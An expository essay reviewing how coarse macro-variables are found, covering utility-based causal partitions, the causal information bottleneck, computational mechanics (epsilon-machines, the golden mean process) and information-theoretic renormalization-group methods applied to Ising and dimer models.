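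The new cause variable has at most two values, however many options there are. It identifies the best option but doesn't rank the others, so an agent who loses access to the best one has to go back to the original options. "Choose something that is not best" is also ambiguous in the same way as "lower your total cholesterol", because the options it covers can have very different effects.

### The simulation

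Kinney and Watson compared the two methods on 10,000 samples from an invented system. The cause $C$ and the effect $E$ each take the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a hidden coin toss influences both. Chalupka's method merged $C=-1$ with $C=1$, and $E=-2$ with $E=2$. The pragmatic method merged $E=-1$ with $E=1$, and $C=-2$ with $C=2$, which both have an expected utility of 2.25 when merely observed. It kept $C=-1$ and $C=1$ separate because their expected utilities are 4.50 and 7.50.

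Both results match what the definitions imply for observational data, so the algorithms work on this example. But the three-valued cause in the output is an intermediate step. The full definition requires intervening on each class and then dividing the classes into best and not best. Solving the simulation's equations for interventions gives expected utilities of about 2.23, 4.51, 7.51 and 2.23 for the four values of $C$ in order. The final step would therefore group $C=-1$ with $C=-2$ and $C=2$, although its expected utility is about twice theirs.

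Under the same equations, the observed probability of $E=1$ is 0.248 for both $C=-1$ and $C=1$, so the original method merges the two values. If an experimenter sets $C$, the probability is about 0.32 for $C=-1$ and 0.19 for $C=1$. Confounding exactly cancels this causal difference in the observed probabilities. This is a problem for the comparison because it makes the system one of the zero-volume exceptions to the Causal Coarsening Theorem.

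Kinney and Watson prove a similar theorem for their own method. Two causes with the same observed expected utility are also pragmatically equivalent under intervention, except in a set of distributions with zero volume. This theorem has the same limitation as the original, because the distributions with exact ties in expected utility normally have zero volume too.

### Where does the utility function come from?

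Kinney and Watson themselves raise the objection that an algorithm given an agent's preferences may simply return them. They reply that scientific discovery, including the discovery of macro-level states from micro-level data, is "a fundamentally goal-oriented process". This is a reasonable defense of using goals to decide which distinctions to keep, since a doctor and an insurer may well need different groupings of the same patients.

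The reply doesn't explain how to discover the goals. The utility function has to assign a number to each combination of cause and effect, so if the effects are photographs, someone must say how good each photograph is. A person who values happiness can do that only by first judging who in the photograph is happy, but happiness is the variable the procedure was supposed to find.

Brodu (2009), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, starts from an observational partition and then merges classes that lead to the same decision. The utility function depends on what the user predicted and what happened, and Brodu says it contains "external information not available in the original data".

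In one of Brodu's examples, a user puts equipment outside if they predict sun and keeps it indoors if they predict rain. Putting it outside has a utility of 1 in sunshine and −2 in rain. Keeping it indoors has a utility of −1 in sunshine and 0 in rain. When the probability of sun is $p$, putting it outside has expected utility $p-2(1-p)=3p-2$ and keeping it indoors has expected utility $-p$, so the equipment should go outside when $p$ exceeds 0.5.

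The best action is therefore the same for forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9, but their expected utilities are −0.2 and 0.7. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.6 both have an expected utility of −0.2 but lead to different actions. Brodu's decisional states group situations only if both the best predictions and the expected utility match. Unlike Kinney and Watson's two-valued cause, they keep information about how good each situation is. With only sun and rain, no two different forecasts meet both conditions. If snow were also possible and did the same damage as rain, forecasts that differed only in the split between rain and snow would be grouped together.

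Brodu shows that no utility function of this kind can split an observational class, because the expected utility of a prediction depends on the situation only through the distribution of outcomes. The same reasoning applies to causal classes when utility depends only on the effect. Conversely, if two causes give some outcome $e$ different probabilities under intervention, a utility function that equals 1 for $e$ and 0 otherwise gives them different expected utilities. The causal partition is therefore the coarsest one that preserves expected utility for every goal concerning the chosen effect.

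I think this is a good reason to learn the causal partition first and apply goals afterwards, at least when experiments are affordable. Someone whose priorities change can then regroup the classes without collecting new data. The argument does not apply to Kinney and Watson's table as it stands, because a Marlboro smoker who dies at 75 gets 50 more units of utility than a smoker of another brand who dies at the same age. If the difference comes from enjoyment, enjoyment should be part of the effect.

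Grouping by decisions can also discard information needed to forecast a system that changes over time. The next decisional state can depend on earlier ones as well as on the current one, so a forecaster may still need the finer partition. Brodu also assumes that acting on a prediction leaves the system unchanged, which is reasonable for weather but not for a doctor deciding whether to give a drug.

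### Merging near-equals without a utility function

There is a way to merge the two cigarette brands without asking what anyone values. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, look for a coarse version $T$ of a cause $X$ that minimizes

$$I(X;T)-\beta\, I_c(Y\mid do(T)).$$

The term $I(X;T)$ measures how much detail about $X$ remains in $T$, and $I_c$ measures how much setting $T$ reduces uncertainty about a chosen target $Y$. The user picks $\beta$, the weight on causal control relative to compression. If only control matters and $T$ has as many values as there are causal classes, the solution is exactly Chalupka's causal partition. A smaller $\beta$ allows more values of $X$ to be merged.

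If the three smoking options have equal weight, knowing whether someone smokes provides about 0.07 bits of information about age at death, and knowing the brand adds about 0.00004 bits. A wide range of $\beta$ therefore gives the grouping that Kinney and Watson wanted, "smoker" and "non-smoker". A tolerance is enough to address their complaint about the brands, and only their complaint about early and late deaths requires something like a utility function. However, the number of bits doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Distinguishing a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident from a two-in-a-million risk provides almost no information, yet a regulator might care a great deal about the increase.

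Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three small invented systems. In the most complex, mutations $X_1$ to $X_4$ at four positions in a mouse gene affect body mass through the expression

$$X_1+X_2+(2-X_3)X_1X_2,$$

where each variable is 1 if the mutation is present and 0 otherwise. The 16 genotypes form four causal classes. The third mutation matters only when the first two are both present, and the fourth never matters. The strain of mouse is a confounder, which the algorithm could observe. With $T$ limited to four values and all the weight on control, the algorithm found the correct classes in 95 percent of runs. It succeeded in 98 percent of runs on a confounded addition problem and in every run on a simpler problem about odd and even numbers. The ordinary information bottleneck, which preserves predictive information instead of causal control, failed when there was confounding.

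Merging causes with different effects again raises the question of which interventions people will use. Setting $T$ to "smoker" could mean handing out either brand, so Simoes and colleagues require a probability for each way of doing this. By default, they make all the fine-grained options equally likely. The probabilities don't affect the prediction when every member of a class has the same effect, but they can once $\beta$ allows members with different effects to merge.

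### Goals in more recent work

Later work in Chalupka's framework has not added a utility function. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* still defines its partitions by the distribution of a chosen effect. Other recent work connects goals with causal models, but generally starts from predefined variables.

*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) argues that causal beliefs should guide judgments of utility, which reverses the usual order. For example, someone who believes that a pill relieves headaches will value taking it differently depending on whether they have a headache. The paper breaks a utility function into local terms that follow a causal graph, so a change in causal beliefs shows which terms need revision. On this view, learning more about what smoking does could change the table of utilities that Kinney and Watson use as an input.

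*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about an agent whose utility function is known. If the agent chooses optimally after every local intervention on its environment, including interventions that hide information from it, its choices almost always determine the causal graph and joint distribution of all the variables that influence its utility. The theorem requires certain regularity conditions and assumes that the agent's decision does not affect those variables. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate. The guarantee does not cover variables that have no influence on utility.

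In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), a learner with planning goals chooses how finely to represent the effects of its interventions. Each underlying quantity has 16 levels, and at every step the learner can see it on a scale of eight, four or two levels. The designers fixed these scales in advance, and each scale groups only neighboring levels, so the learner could never form a class such as "very low or very high".

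## Proofs about the smallest summary that predicts the future

Computational mechanics groups histories, which are sequences of an instrument's past measurements, instead of images. The effect of interest is everything the same instrument will record later, so researchers don't have to choose a specific behavior, such as a neuron firing. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the approach in 1989. According to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), it refined earlier methods for identifying chaos in turbulent fluids.

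Two pasts belong to the same causal state when they give the same distribution over futures:

$$\overleftarrow{s}\sim\overleftarrow{s}'\iff P(\overrightarrow{S}\mid\overleftarrow{s})=P(\overrightarrow{S}\mid\overleftarrow{s}').$$

Here $\overleftarrow{s}$ is the complete record up to now and $\overrightarrow{S}$ is the record from now on. The epsilon-machine of the process consists of the causal states and the probabilities of moving between them as each new symbol arrives. Despite their name, the causal states form an observational partition, with pasts in place of images.

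### The golden mean process

The standard small example is the golden mean process, a stream of 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1, and after a 1, either symbol is equally likely. There are 2, 3, 5 and 8 allowed sequences of lengths one to four, and the ratio between successive counts approaches the golden ratio, which gives the process its name.

Only the last symbol matters for prediction. State $A$ contains every past that ends in 1, and state $B$ contains every past that ends in 0. From $A$, the process emits a 1 and stays in $A$ with probability 1/2, and otherwise emits a 0 and moves to $B$. From $B$, it always emits a 1 and returns to $A$. In the long run $P(B)=\tfrac12 P(A)$, so $A$ has probability 2/3 and $B$ has probability 1/3.

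The stored information, or statistical complexity, is the entropy of the current state:

$$C=-\tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23-\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13\approx0.918\text{ bits}.$$

The entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next symbol once the state is known. This uncertainty is one bit in $A$ and zero in $B$, so the entropy rate is $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times0\approx0.667$ bits. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) also reports that the whole past carries $\log_2 3-\tfrac43\approx0.252$ bits of information about the whole future. A predictor therefore has to remember 0.918 bits to gain 0.252 bits about the future.

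### Sufficient, minimal and unique

In *Computational Mechanics* (1999; journal version 2001), Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are the best possible summary of the past for prediction. They assumed that measurements take discrete values at discrete times, that the statistics do not change over time, and that the analyst knows the exact probability of every sequence.

Causal states are sufficient, meaning that they predict as well as the full past. No summary $R$ of the past can do better than the past itself, because discarding information never reduces uncertainty. By construction, the causal state $\mathcal{S}$ gives the same probabilities as the full past, so for futures of any length $L$

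$$H[\overrightarrow{S}^{L}\mid R]\;\ge\;H[\overrightarrow{S}^{L}\mid\overleftarrow{S}]\;=\;H[\overrightarrow{S}^{L}\mid\mathcal{S}],$$

where $H$ is entropy.

Causal states are also minimal, meaning that no summary that predicts equally well has less entropy. Suppose a class in another summary mixed pasts from two causal states. Its forecast would be a blend of two different distributions, and a blend has more entropy than its parts have on average, so that summary would predict worse than the causal states. Each class of an equally predictive summary must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts with zero total probability. The causal state is then a function of that summary, and a function of a variable cannot have more entropy than the variable itself.

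In the golden mean process, a summary that keeps the last two symbols has three equally likely classes: 01, 10 and 11. It stores 1.585 bits and predicts no better than the two causal states. A summary that stores nothing leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol, compared with 0.667 bits for either of the others.

Uniqueness follows from the identity

$$H[\mathcal{S}]-H[\mathcal{S}\mid R]=H[R]-H[R\mid\mathcal{S}].$$

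If a summary $R$ predicts the future as well as $\mathcal{S}$ does, then $H[\mathcal{S}\mid R]=0$, which means $R$ determines $\mathcal{S}$. If $R$ also stores the same amount of information as $\mathcal{S}$, then $H[R\mid\mathcal{S}]=0$ too, so each summary determines the other. They differ only in their labels and in how they treat pasts that never occur.

This result leaves less ambiguity than most identifiability results because observed probabilities fully determine the summary, whereas finding the causal partition of images generally requires experiments. Real data give only estimates of those probabilities, so nearly equal ones are hard to tell apart here too. The minimality theorem applies to summaries that predict futures of every length. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that a simpler summary is sometimes enough for predicting just the next few symbols.

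### What the observer chooses

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, use these theorems to ask whether the macrostates of physics are objective or merely reflect ignorance of the molecules. If they reflected only ignorance, an ice cube would melt when someone lost enough information about its molecules. But purely objective macrostates should allow only one correct level of description, and physicists successfully describe the same fluid both by its overall temperature and by its density at each point.

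On Shalizi and Moore's account, the observer chooses what to measure, and the system's dynamics determine how the recorded histories group into causal states. These states sometimes match the original measurements, as with the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium. In other cases the measurements are too coarse. For example, the current position of a particle moving at constant velocity does not predict its next position, but two successive positions do, so using both in effect adds velocity to the observer's variables.

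The measurements can also be too fine. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up in a common direction but have no front or back. An instrument that records their orientation as an arrow instead of a line adds a distinction that never improves a forecast.

Once the observables are chosen, only one coarsest set of states predicts them optimally. Different observables generally lead to different states, and Shalizi and Moore conclude that no choice of observables is naturally preferred.

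Levels of description can be compared by the share of their stored information that helps predict the future. For a cubic centimeter of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help predict its value a millisecond later, a ratio of 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes about $6.6\times10^{20}$ bits, and the ratio is about 0.5 even over a nanosecond. Shalizi and Moore say that a coarse variable "emerges" from a finer one when its ratio is higher. However, a high ratio is weak evidence that a variable is important, because any quantity that varies between systems but stays constant within each one has a ratio of 1.

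Shalizi and Moore also admit that they cannot explain why temperature is useful for almost every physical system. Their theory shows only what follows from choosing to measure it.

### Levels that predict themselves

Even a good coarse variable might be easier to forecast with some microscopic detail. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, test for this by building two machines for a coarse variable $Z$ computed from a microstate $X$. The epsilon-machine groups pasts of $Z$ by what they predict about the future of $Z$. The upsilon-machine groups pasts of $X$ by what they predict about the future of $Z$. If the states of the two machines correspond one to one, $Z$ is "causally closed". Rosas and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to

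$$I(\overleftarrow{Z};\overrightarrow{Z})=I(\overleftarrow{X};\overrightarrow{Z}),$$

where $I$ is the information that one variable provides about another. In other words, the microscopic record adds nothing to forecasts of $Z$. They compare such variables to software, since the result of adding two numbers on a computer does not depend on the details of its transistors. If $Z$ is a function of the current microstate, closure also implies that its epsilon-machine is a coarse-graining of the microscopic one.

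One example is a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule switches chambers with probability $q$. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, no matter which 30, that number falls with probability $0.75q$ and rises with probability $0.25q$. The number on the left is therefore causally closed. Whether the left chamber holds a majority is not causally closed, because a majority of 21 can disappear at the next step, while a majority of 40 cannot.

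The same calculation shows that the number of molecules on the left within any chosen subset is also closed, and 40 molecules have more than a trillion subsets. Rosas and colleagues arrange closed variables in a hierarchy from fine to coarse, and they treat variables with equivalent epsilon-machines as performing the same computation. This rule removes pure noise, which has a single causal state. It might also merge subsets of equal size, but subsets of different sizes have different machines. Testing for closure can confirm that the total is self-contained, but it gives no reason to prefer the total to a count of how many of molecules 3, 17 and 22 are on the left.

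### What "causal" means here

Shalizi and Crutchfield say that causality enters their theory only in an "extremely weak sense", namely that one class of events regularly follows another. Suppose two devices each show a golden mean sequence on a display. In the first, a mechanism reads the display and prints a 1 whenever it finds a 0. In the second, a hidden mechanism generates the sequence and the display only copies it. The two sequences have identical statistics, so their epsilon-machines are identical.

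Suppose someone forces the display to show 0 at a randomly chosen moment. The first device always shows a 1 next. In the second device, the change to the display doesn't affect the hidden mechanism, so a 1 follows with its usual probability of 2/3. The hidden mechanism is a confounder because it influences both each symbol and the one after it. The epsilon-machine predicts a 1 with certainty in both cases, which is wrong for the second device.

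Causal states do not establish the direction of causation either. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) shows that the golden mean process has the same epsilon-machine whether it is read forwards or backwards. For many other processes the two machines differ, but the analyst still decides which way to read the record.

Prediction and intervention agree under strong conditions, which *Engineering Emergence* (2025) spells out. If the recorded state fully characterizes the system, there are no hidden confounders, and the next state depends only on the present one, then

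$$P(X_{t+1}\mid X_t=x)=P(X_{t+1}\mid do(X_t=x)).$$

The two-chamber gas meets these conditions because it is a fully specified model, but a brain scan or a weather record does not. Rosas and colleagues therefore limit their claims about intervention to fully observed systems. For other systems, they treat causal states as the best available predictors.

Chalupka and colleagues trace their method to computational mechanics and add the distinction between observing a microstate and setting it. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats epsilon-machines as a special case of causal abstraction, in which a coarse causal model predicts the effects of interventions consistently with a finer one. The second display shows that this classification can be right only when the observed probabilities still hold under intervention.

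### Adding actions

*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends the theory to systems that receive inputs, using a model called an epsilon-transducer. The model groups together histories that give the same predictions about outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. When an experimenter chooses the inputs, these are predictions about interventions. *Directed Information* (2026) makes the same connection through the causal conditional, which is the distribution that results from setting a whole input sequence from outside.

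*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of actions can matter. Its example is an environment with a hidden state of 0 or 1. One action resets the state by a fair coin toss, the other holds it fixed, and both produce a noisy reading of the state. If readings are wrong 10 percent of the time, a reading of 1 after a reset gives state 1 a probability of 0.9. A second reading of 1, taken during a hold, raises the probability to 0.988, and a third raises it to 0.9986. An agent could hold the state indefinitely, and each further reading of 1 would raise the probability again, so a model that covers all possible actions needs infinitely many causal states.

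Baltieri and colleagues then connect the environment to a simple controller that resets, holds once or twice, and resets again. The combined system has five causal states. A model of the environment restricted to actions the controller takes has six, one of which stands for "this action never happens here". They prove that the other states of such a restricted model are always functions of the causal states of the combined system.

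A small model learned by watching one agent may therefore be small because the agent does so little. It can predict that agent's experience perfectly but cannot predict what a third hold would do. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) points out that even when the transducer's states are fixed, the amount of information they store depends on the inputs.

The smallest model is not necessarily the easiest to understand. Two independent golden mean processes have four joint causal states, but a person would describe them as two variables with two values each. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) gives a way to split a transducer's states into separate parts when the system itself divides into modules. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study simulated environments for testing AI agents and find a basic trade-off between efficiency and interpretability,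 so no single model is best for every purpose.

### Distinctions that leave no trace

Shalizi and Moore call a distinction between macrostates "meaningless" when it makes no difference to later observations. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction, but people care about many things that leave no trace. Suppose a patient feels pain during an operation, a drug erases the memory, and all later measurements are the same as if there had been no pain. Even if a monitor records the pain as it happens, the histories with and without pain predict the same future once the operation is over, so they belong to the same causal state. The patient's family could still reasonably think the difference matters.

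In the golden mean process, the two causal states contain no information about whether the number of 0s so far is even or odd, even if someone cares about it. If the display also showed "even" or "odd", a predictor would have to keep track of this, and the process would have four causal states and store 1.918 bits instead of 0.918. The causal states keep whatever is needed to predict the chosen observables, so adding a valued quantity to the observables ensures that it is kept. But someone must already be able to measure that quantity, and happiness is much harder to measure than a count of 0s.

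Applying a utility function afterwards cannot restore a distinction that the predictive classes have lost. Brodu's decisional states, for example, only merge those classes. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that it is easy to construct decision problems in which the best rule does not use causal states.

Measuring the argon's complete microstate would preserve much more of the past, but each microstate is its own causal state, so the method would summarize nothing.

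## Coarse-graining in physics and its automation by machine learning

Shalizi and Moore left open why temperature is worth measuring in almost any physical system. For systems made of many similar parts, physicists have a partial answer in a procedure called the renormalization group. They average over short distances, work out the law the averages obey, and repeat, tracking which features of the law grow and which fade. Leo Kadanoff introduced the averaging step in 1966 to study magnets, and Kenneth Wilson turned it into a general theory in the early 1970s (Arz 2026, *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space*).

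### Summing out every second spin

The Ising chain is a row of spins, each either up ($s_i=+1$) or down ($s_i=-1$). The probability of an arrangement is

$$P(s)\propto \exp\Big(K\sum_i s_i s_{i+1}\Big),$$

where the coupling $K$ measures how strongly neighbors tend to agree. It is large when the material is cold and zero when it is infinitely hot.

To remove the middle one of three neighboring spins, add up the contributions from its two possible values:

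$$\sum_{s_2=\pm1} e^{K s_2(s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\big(K(s_1+s_3)\big).$$

This equals $2\cosh 2K$ when the outer spins agree and 2 when they disagree. A direct coupling $K'$ between the outer spins would favor agreement by a factor of $e^{2K'}$, so $e^{2K'}=\cosh 2K$ and

$$K'=\tfrac12\ln\cosh 2K .$$

The surviving spins obey a law of the same form with a weaker coupling. Starting from $K=1$, the coupling falls to about 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01 in successive rounds. The survivors' statistics stay the same. In the original chain, the correlation between spins $n$ places apart is $(\tanh K)^n$, which is 0.76 for neighbors and 0.58 for spins two places apart. The new coupling gives exactly the same correlation, 0.58, for adjacent survivors.

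A colder chain with $K=10$ takes more steps. After 30 steps, each remaining spin represents about a billion original spins, and the coupling is again about 0.01. At large enough scales, the spins in any chain above absolute zero look like independent coin tosses. Only $K=0$ and infinite $K$ stay the same from step to step, so these are the fixed points.

On a two-dimensional grid, a system can also keep fluctuating at every scale, which happens when its coupling is exactly at a critical value of about 0.44. Couplings above this value grow toward perfect order, and couplings below it fade. The calculation is harder than in one dimension, because removing a spin with four neighbors leaves a term that links all four. Physicists therefore often replace each 2-by-2 block with a single spin chosen by majority vote.

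### Relevant quantities and universality

Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small change in the law by some factor. A quantity is relevant if its factor is greater than 1 and irrelevant if it is less than 1. When the scale doubles in $d$ dimensions, the factor is

$$2^{\,d-\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$, the scaling dimension, describes how quickly the correlations of the corresponding variable fade with distance $r$. At the critical point they fall as $r^{-2\Delta}$.

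In the two-dimensional Ising model, magnetization (the average spin) has $\Delta=1/8$ and energy has $\Delta=1$. As distance increases from 1 to 100, magnetization correlations fall to about a third of their value and energy correlations fall to a ten-thousandth. Each doubling of scale multiplies the effect of a weak magnetic field by about 3.7 and the effect of any deviation from the critical temperature by 2. A quantity with $\Delta=4$ shrinks fourfold at each doubling, or by a factor of about a million after ten doublings.

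All the irrelevant details of a microscopic law fade in this way, however many there are. Systems with very different laws can therefore flow to the same fixed point, and physicists place such systems in the same universality class. Members of a class share critical exponents, the numbers that describe how their properties change near the transition. According to *Data Field Theory* (2026), these exponents are essentially independent of the type of interaction and the shape of the lattice. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) gives the example of water and uniaxial magnets (magnets whose atoms point one way or the other along a single axis). They belong to the same class even though they consist of different atoms obeying different force laws.

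The variables differ, however. In the magnet the important one is magnetization, and in water near its critical point it is the difference between the density and its critical value. Universality means that the two play the same role in the same large-scale law.

### Information about distant surroundings

Majority vote works for magnets because physicists already know that magnetization matters. Zhao, Fogler and You (2025), in *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow*, point out that majority vote fails for antiferromagnets, where neighboring spins tend to point in opposite directions. In a perfectly ordered antiferromagnet, every 2-by-2 block has two spins up and two down, so every vote is a tie and the order disappears.

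Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, proposed a rule for choosing the block variable automatically. Take a block $\mathcal V$, ignore a buffer zone around it, and call what lies beyond the buffer the environment $\mathcal E$. Then choose the summary $\mathcal H$ of the block that maximizes

$$I(\mathcal H:\mathcal E)=\sum_{h,e}P(h,e)\log\frac{P(h,e)}{P(h)P(e)},$$

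the mutual information between the summary and the environment. The buffer is there so that correlations between close neighbors don't count.

They trained neural networks on simulated samples from two systems. For 2-by-2 blocks of the Ising model, with one binary output, the network learned to give all four spins equal weight, reproducing Kadanoff's block spin. They then applied the method repeatedly, up to four times, to grids of 128 by 128 spins. From the results, they estimated the critical temperature to within 1 percent. They also estimated the exponent $\nu$, which describes how the range of correlations grows near the transition, at $1.0\pm0.15$, compared with its exact value of 1.

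The second, harder system was a grid in which rods called dimers lie along the edges so that exactly one rod touches each grid point. The right large-scale variables resemble electric fields. Physicists had found them through a mathematical mapping, and the algorithm recovered them without being given that mapping. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of spins locked to each other but to nothing else. These made a regular and conspicuous pattern, which the algorithm filtered out. A network trained to reproduce the data found quite different features. The comparison distinguishes what stands out in the data from what carries information over long distances.

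### The best variable depends on its container

In *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018) asked why keeping this information should give a simple law. They proved that if each summary retains everything its block reveals about the environment, coarse-graining does not lengthen the range of the interactions. The proof starts in one dimension, where the distant regions to the left and right of a block are independent once its summary is known, so the new law needs no direct coupling between them.

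A summary of fixed size usually loses some information, and Lenggenhager and colleagues have no proof for that case. Instead, they examined the Ising chain, replacing each pair of spins with one. Rules that kept more information generally produced weaker long-range and four-spin interactions, at least when the rule depended strongly on the original spins.

For $K=0.1$ and a buffer of one spin on each side, keeping the first spin preserves about half of the pair's information about the environment, while a majority vote preserves only about 30 percent. The vote does worse because two spins often tie, and a binary variable cannot record all three possible values of their sum (−2, 0 and 2). In two dimensions, with four spins to a block, a majority vote preserves more than keeping one spin. The best variable therefore depends on the block size and on how many values the variable may take, both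 of which the researcher usually fixes beforehand.

The chain as a whole retains the half that a single surviving spin loses. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (Chen, 2026) uses a stricter test with no buffer, under which coarse-graining a region must preserve all of the region's mutual information with everything outside it. Equivalently, some local operation must be able to restore the original distribution. Removing every second spin from the Ising chain passes this test, because each removed spin sits between two surviving spins that screen it from the rest of the chain.

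### From mutual information to relevance

The link with relevance comes from Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*. They used the ordinary information bottleneck, which Simoes and colleagues later adapted to causal control, and minimized

$$I(\mathcal V;\mathcal H)-\beta\, I(\mathcal H;\mathcal E).$$

When $\beta$ is small, the best summary retains nothing. As $\beta$ increases, the summary begins to track one feature of the block at a threshold, then adds others at higher thresholds. Gordon and colleagues proved that, under strong compression, the best summary depends on the block only through the variable with the lowest scaling dimension. This fits the decay rates above, since a wide buffer filters out energy correlations far more thoroughly than magnetization correlations.

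The proof covers critical systems with short-range interactions on a cylinder, with a buffer much longer than the circumference. In a numerical check on a critical Ising model on a cylinder three spins in circumference, the threshold and the summary closely matched the prediction, and the feature was the magnetization at the block's edge. The theorem is strong evidence that the method finds something physicists independently regard as fundamental. However, its conditions are narrow, and a brain or an economy does not obviously meet any of them.

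Mutual information is hard to estimate for large systems. Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, addressed this by training two networks together. One compresses the block, and the other learns to tell whether a summary and an environment came from the same sample. The better the second network does this, the more information the summary must contain about the environment, so its performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information between them.

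Gökmen and colleagues tested the estimator on dimers whose interactions favor parallel alignment. Below a temperature of about 0.65 in the model's units, the dimers settle into one of four column patterns, and the estimator found exactly two bits of long-range information, enough to identify the pattern. At high temperature it found the electric fields. They used the learned variables to calculate a scaling dimension of 1.00037, where theory predicts 1.

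At low temperature, separate training runs found different pairs of variables that labeled the four patterns equally well. One variable also appeared to reveal an additional kind of order, which vanishes as the system grows. An investigator without a theory of dimers could easily have mistaken this order for a property of the material.

The companion paper, *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021), shows that the best variable depends on the temperature and the type of magnet. In a cold Ising magnet, it is the sum of all the spins in the block. Near the critical temperature, it is the sum of the spins on the block's boundary. In a hot magnet, the learned weights are random because there is almost no long-range information to keep. For the antiferromagnet, where majority vote fails, the algorithm learned to add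 the spins with alternating signs.

### Learning the law as well

Zhao and colleagues' 2025 method learns the new law along with the new variables. Its network is invertible, so it turns each fine-grained configuration into a coarse one plus a set of leftover numbers, and training pushes the leftovers to behave like independent noise. On an exactly solvable one-dimensional model, the best transformation keeps every second site. On a two-dimensional model in the Ising class, the network learned to average locally. Its estimate of $\nu$ was 0.885, about 11 percent below the exact value. The coarse grids were only 2 by 2, which probably accounts for much of the error.

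The training formula used by Zhao and colleagues includes the energy function of the fine-grained system. It also assumes that the coarse system has an energy function of the same form with two adjustable numbers, although an exact calculation would need infinitely many. The method therefore requires much more than a set of unlabeled samples, even though Zhao and colleagues describe it as needing no prior knowledge of the model.

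*Exact and Near-Exact Inverse Renormalization Group with Constrained Monte Carlo* (2026) runs the procedure in reverse, generating configurations on a grid of $32^3$ sites from configurations on $16^3$. The researchers tuned the transformation until selected measurements, including correlations at long wavelengths, matched those of equilibrium samples. Optimizing directly on the enlarged grids improved the match, but people still chose which measurements to match.

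### How objective are the variables?

Universality is the best argument that some macro-variables are objective features of the world. If magnetization were just a convenient human summary, it would be a remarkable coincidence that its counterpart in water obeys the same law with the same exponents. *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* adds that a system's universality class stays the same however many times the system is coarse-grained, and that membership in the class supports predictions about materials nobody has measured yet.

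Someone has to choose the coarse-graining rule, and a bad choice can make the result wrong. In *Cluster Representation of Renormalization Group Transformations*, Arz (2026) studied rules for 2-by-2 blocks in which a unanimous block keeps its direction, a tie is decided by a coin toss, and a three-to-one block follows the minority with probability $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1/4, cold magnets correctly flow to perfect order and hot ones to complete disorder. If $\alpha$ is between 1/4 and 1/2, every magnet above absolute zero flows to complete disorder, so the rule erases the distinction between a magnet and a non-magnet.

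The choice between rules matters because one loses a real difference that the other keeps. But Arz's proof does not settle what happens at the critical temperature under the good rules, which is the case that matters for universality. In some known examples, the coarse-grained system also obeys no well-behaved interaction law. Most of these examples concern low temperatures, but Arz describes the mathematical foundations as still incomplete in many areas after more than 50 years.

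The choice of how to define distance is more fundamental. In a magnet, the forces determine it, because each spin interacts directly only with those nearby. An analyst could recover the order of the spins in an Ising chain from their correlations, even if their labels were shuffled. Distance is harder to define in irregular networks, where a few links can connect any two points. *Laplacian Renormalization Group* (2024) calls coarse-graining there "quite problematic and arbitrary", because it is unclear which neighborhoods count as equivalent. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) raises the same difficulty for the brain, where physicists lack many of their usual guides, including locality.

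Someone must also decide that the long range is what matters. *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group* (2021) explains that most versions of the renormalization group need an ordering of the system's modes, or patterns of variation, in advance, whereas the information bottleneck needs a specified "relevance variable". The method gives different variables if the relevance variable describes later times rather than distant places. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (2023) finds that the most predictive variables are then the ones that change most slowly. Gordon and colleagues themselves write that relevant features are meaningful only "relative to the task at hand".

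What the mutual-information method keeps also depends on the choice of samples. Distant regions of air at a fixed temperature are almost independent, so the method would find nothing to keep. If the samples came from rooms at different temperatures, the average energy in one region would be informative about every other region, and the method would keep it. Whether temperature is a natural latent depends on the same kind of shared information.

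The most defensible conclusion, similar to Shalizi and Moore's, is that once someone has specified the distance, the range of interest and the population of samples, the large-scale variables are largely a matter of fact, apart from relabelings and ties. In physics, the distance is unusually easy to choose.

### Large-scale relevance is not causal relevance

Mutual information is symmetric and describes only what an observer sees. Suppose the spins in a material don't interact, but a strong hidden magnetic field points them all up in half of the samples and all down in the other half. The magnetization of a block then carries one bit of information about spins far away, as it does in a cold magnet. Flipping the block by hand would not affect those spins, because the correlation comes from the field, which is a confounder. Avoiding the mistake of treating the block's magnetization as a cause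 of the distant spins would require a causal partition, with the distant surroundings as the effect.

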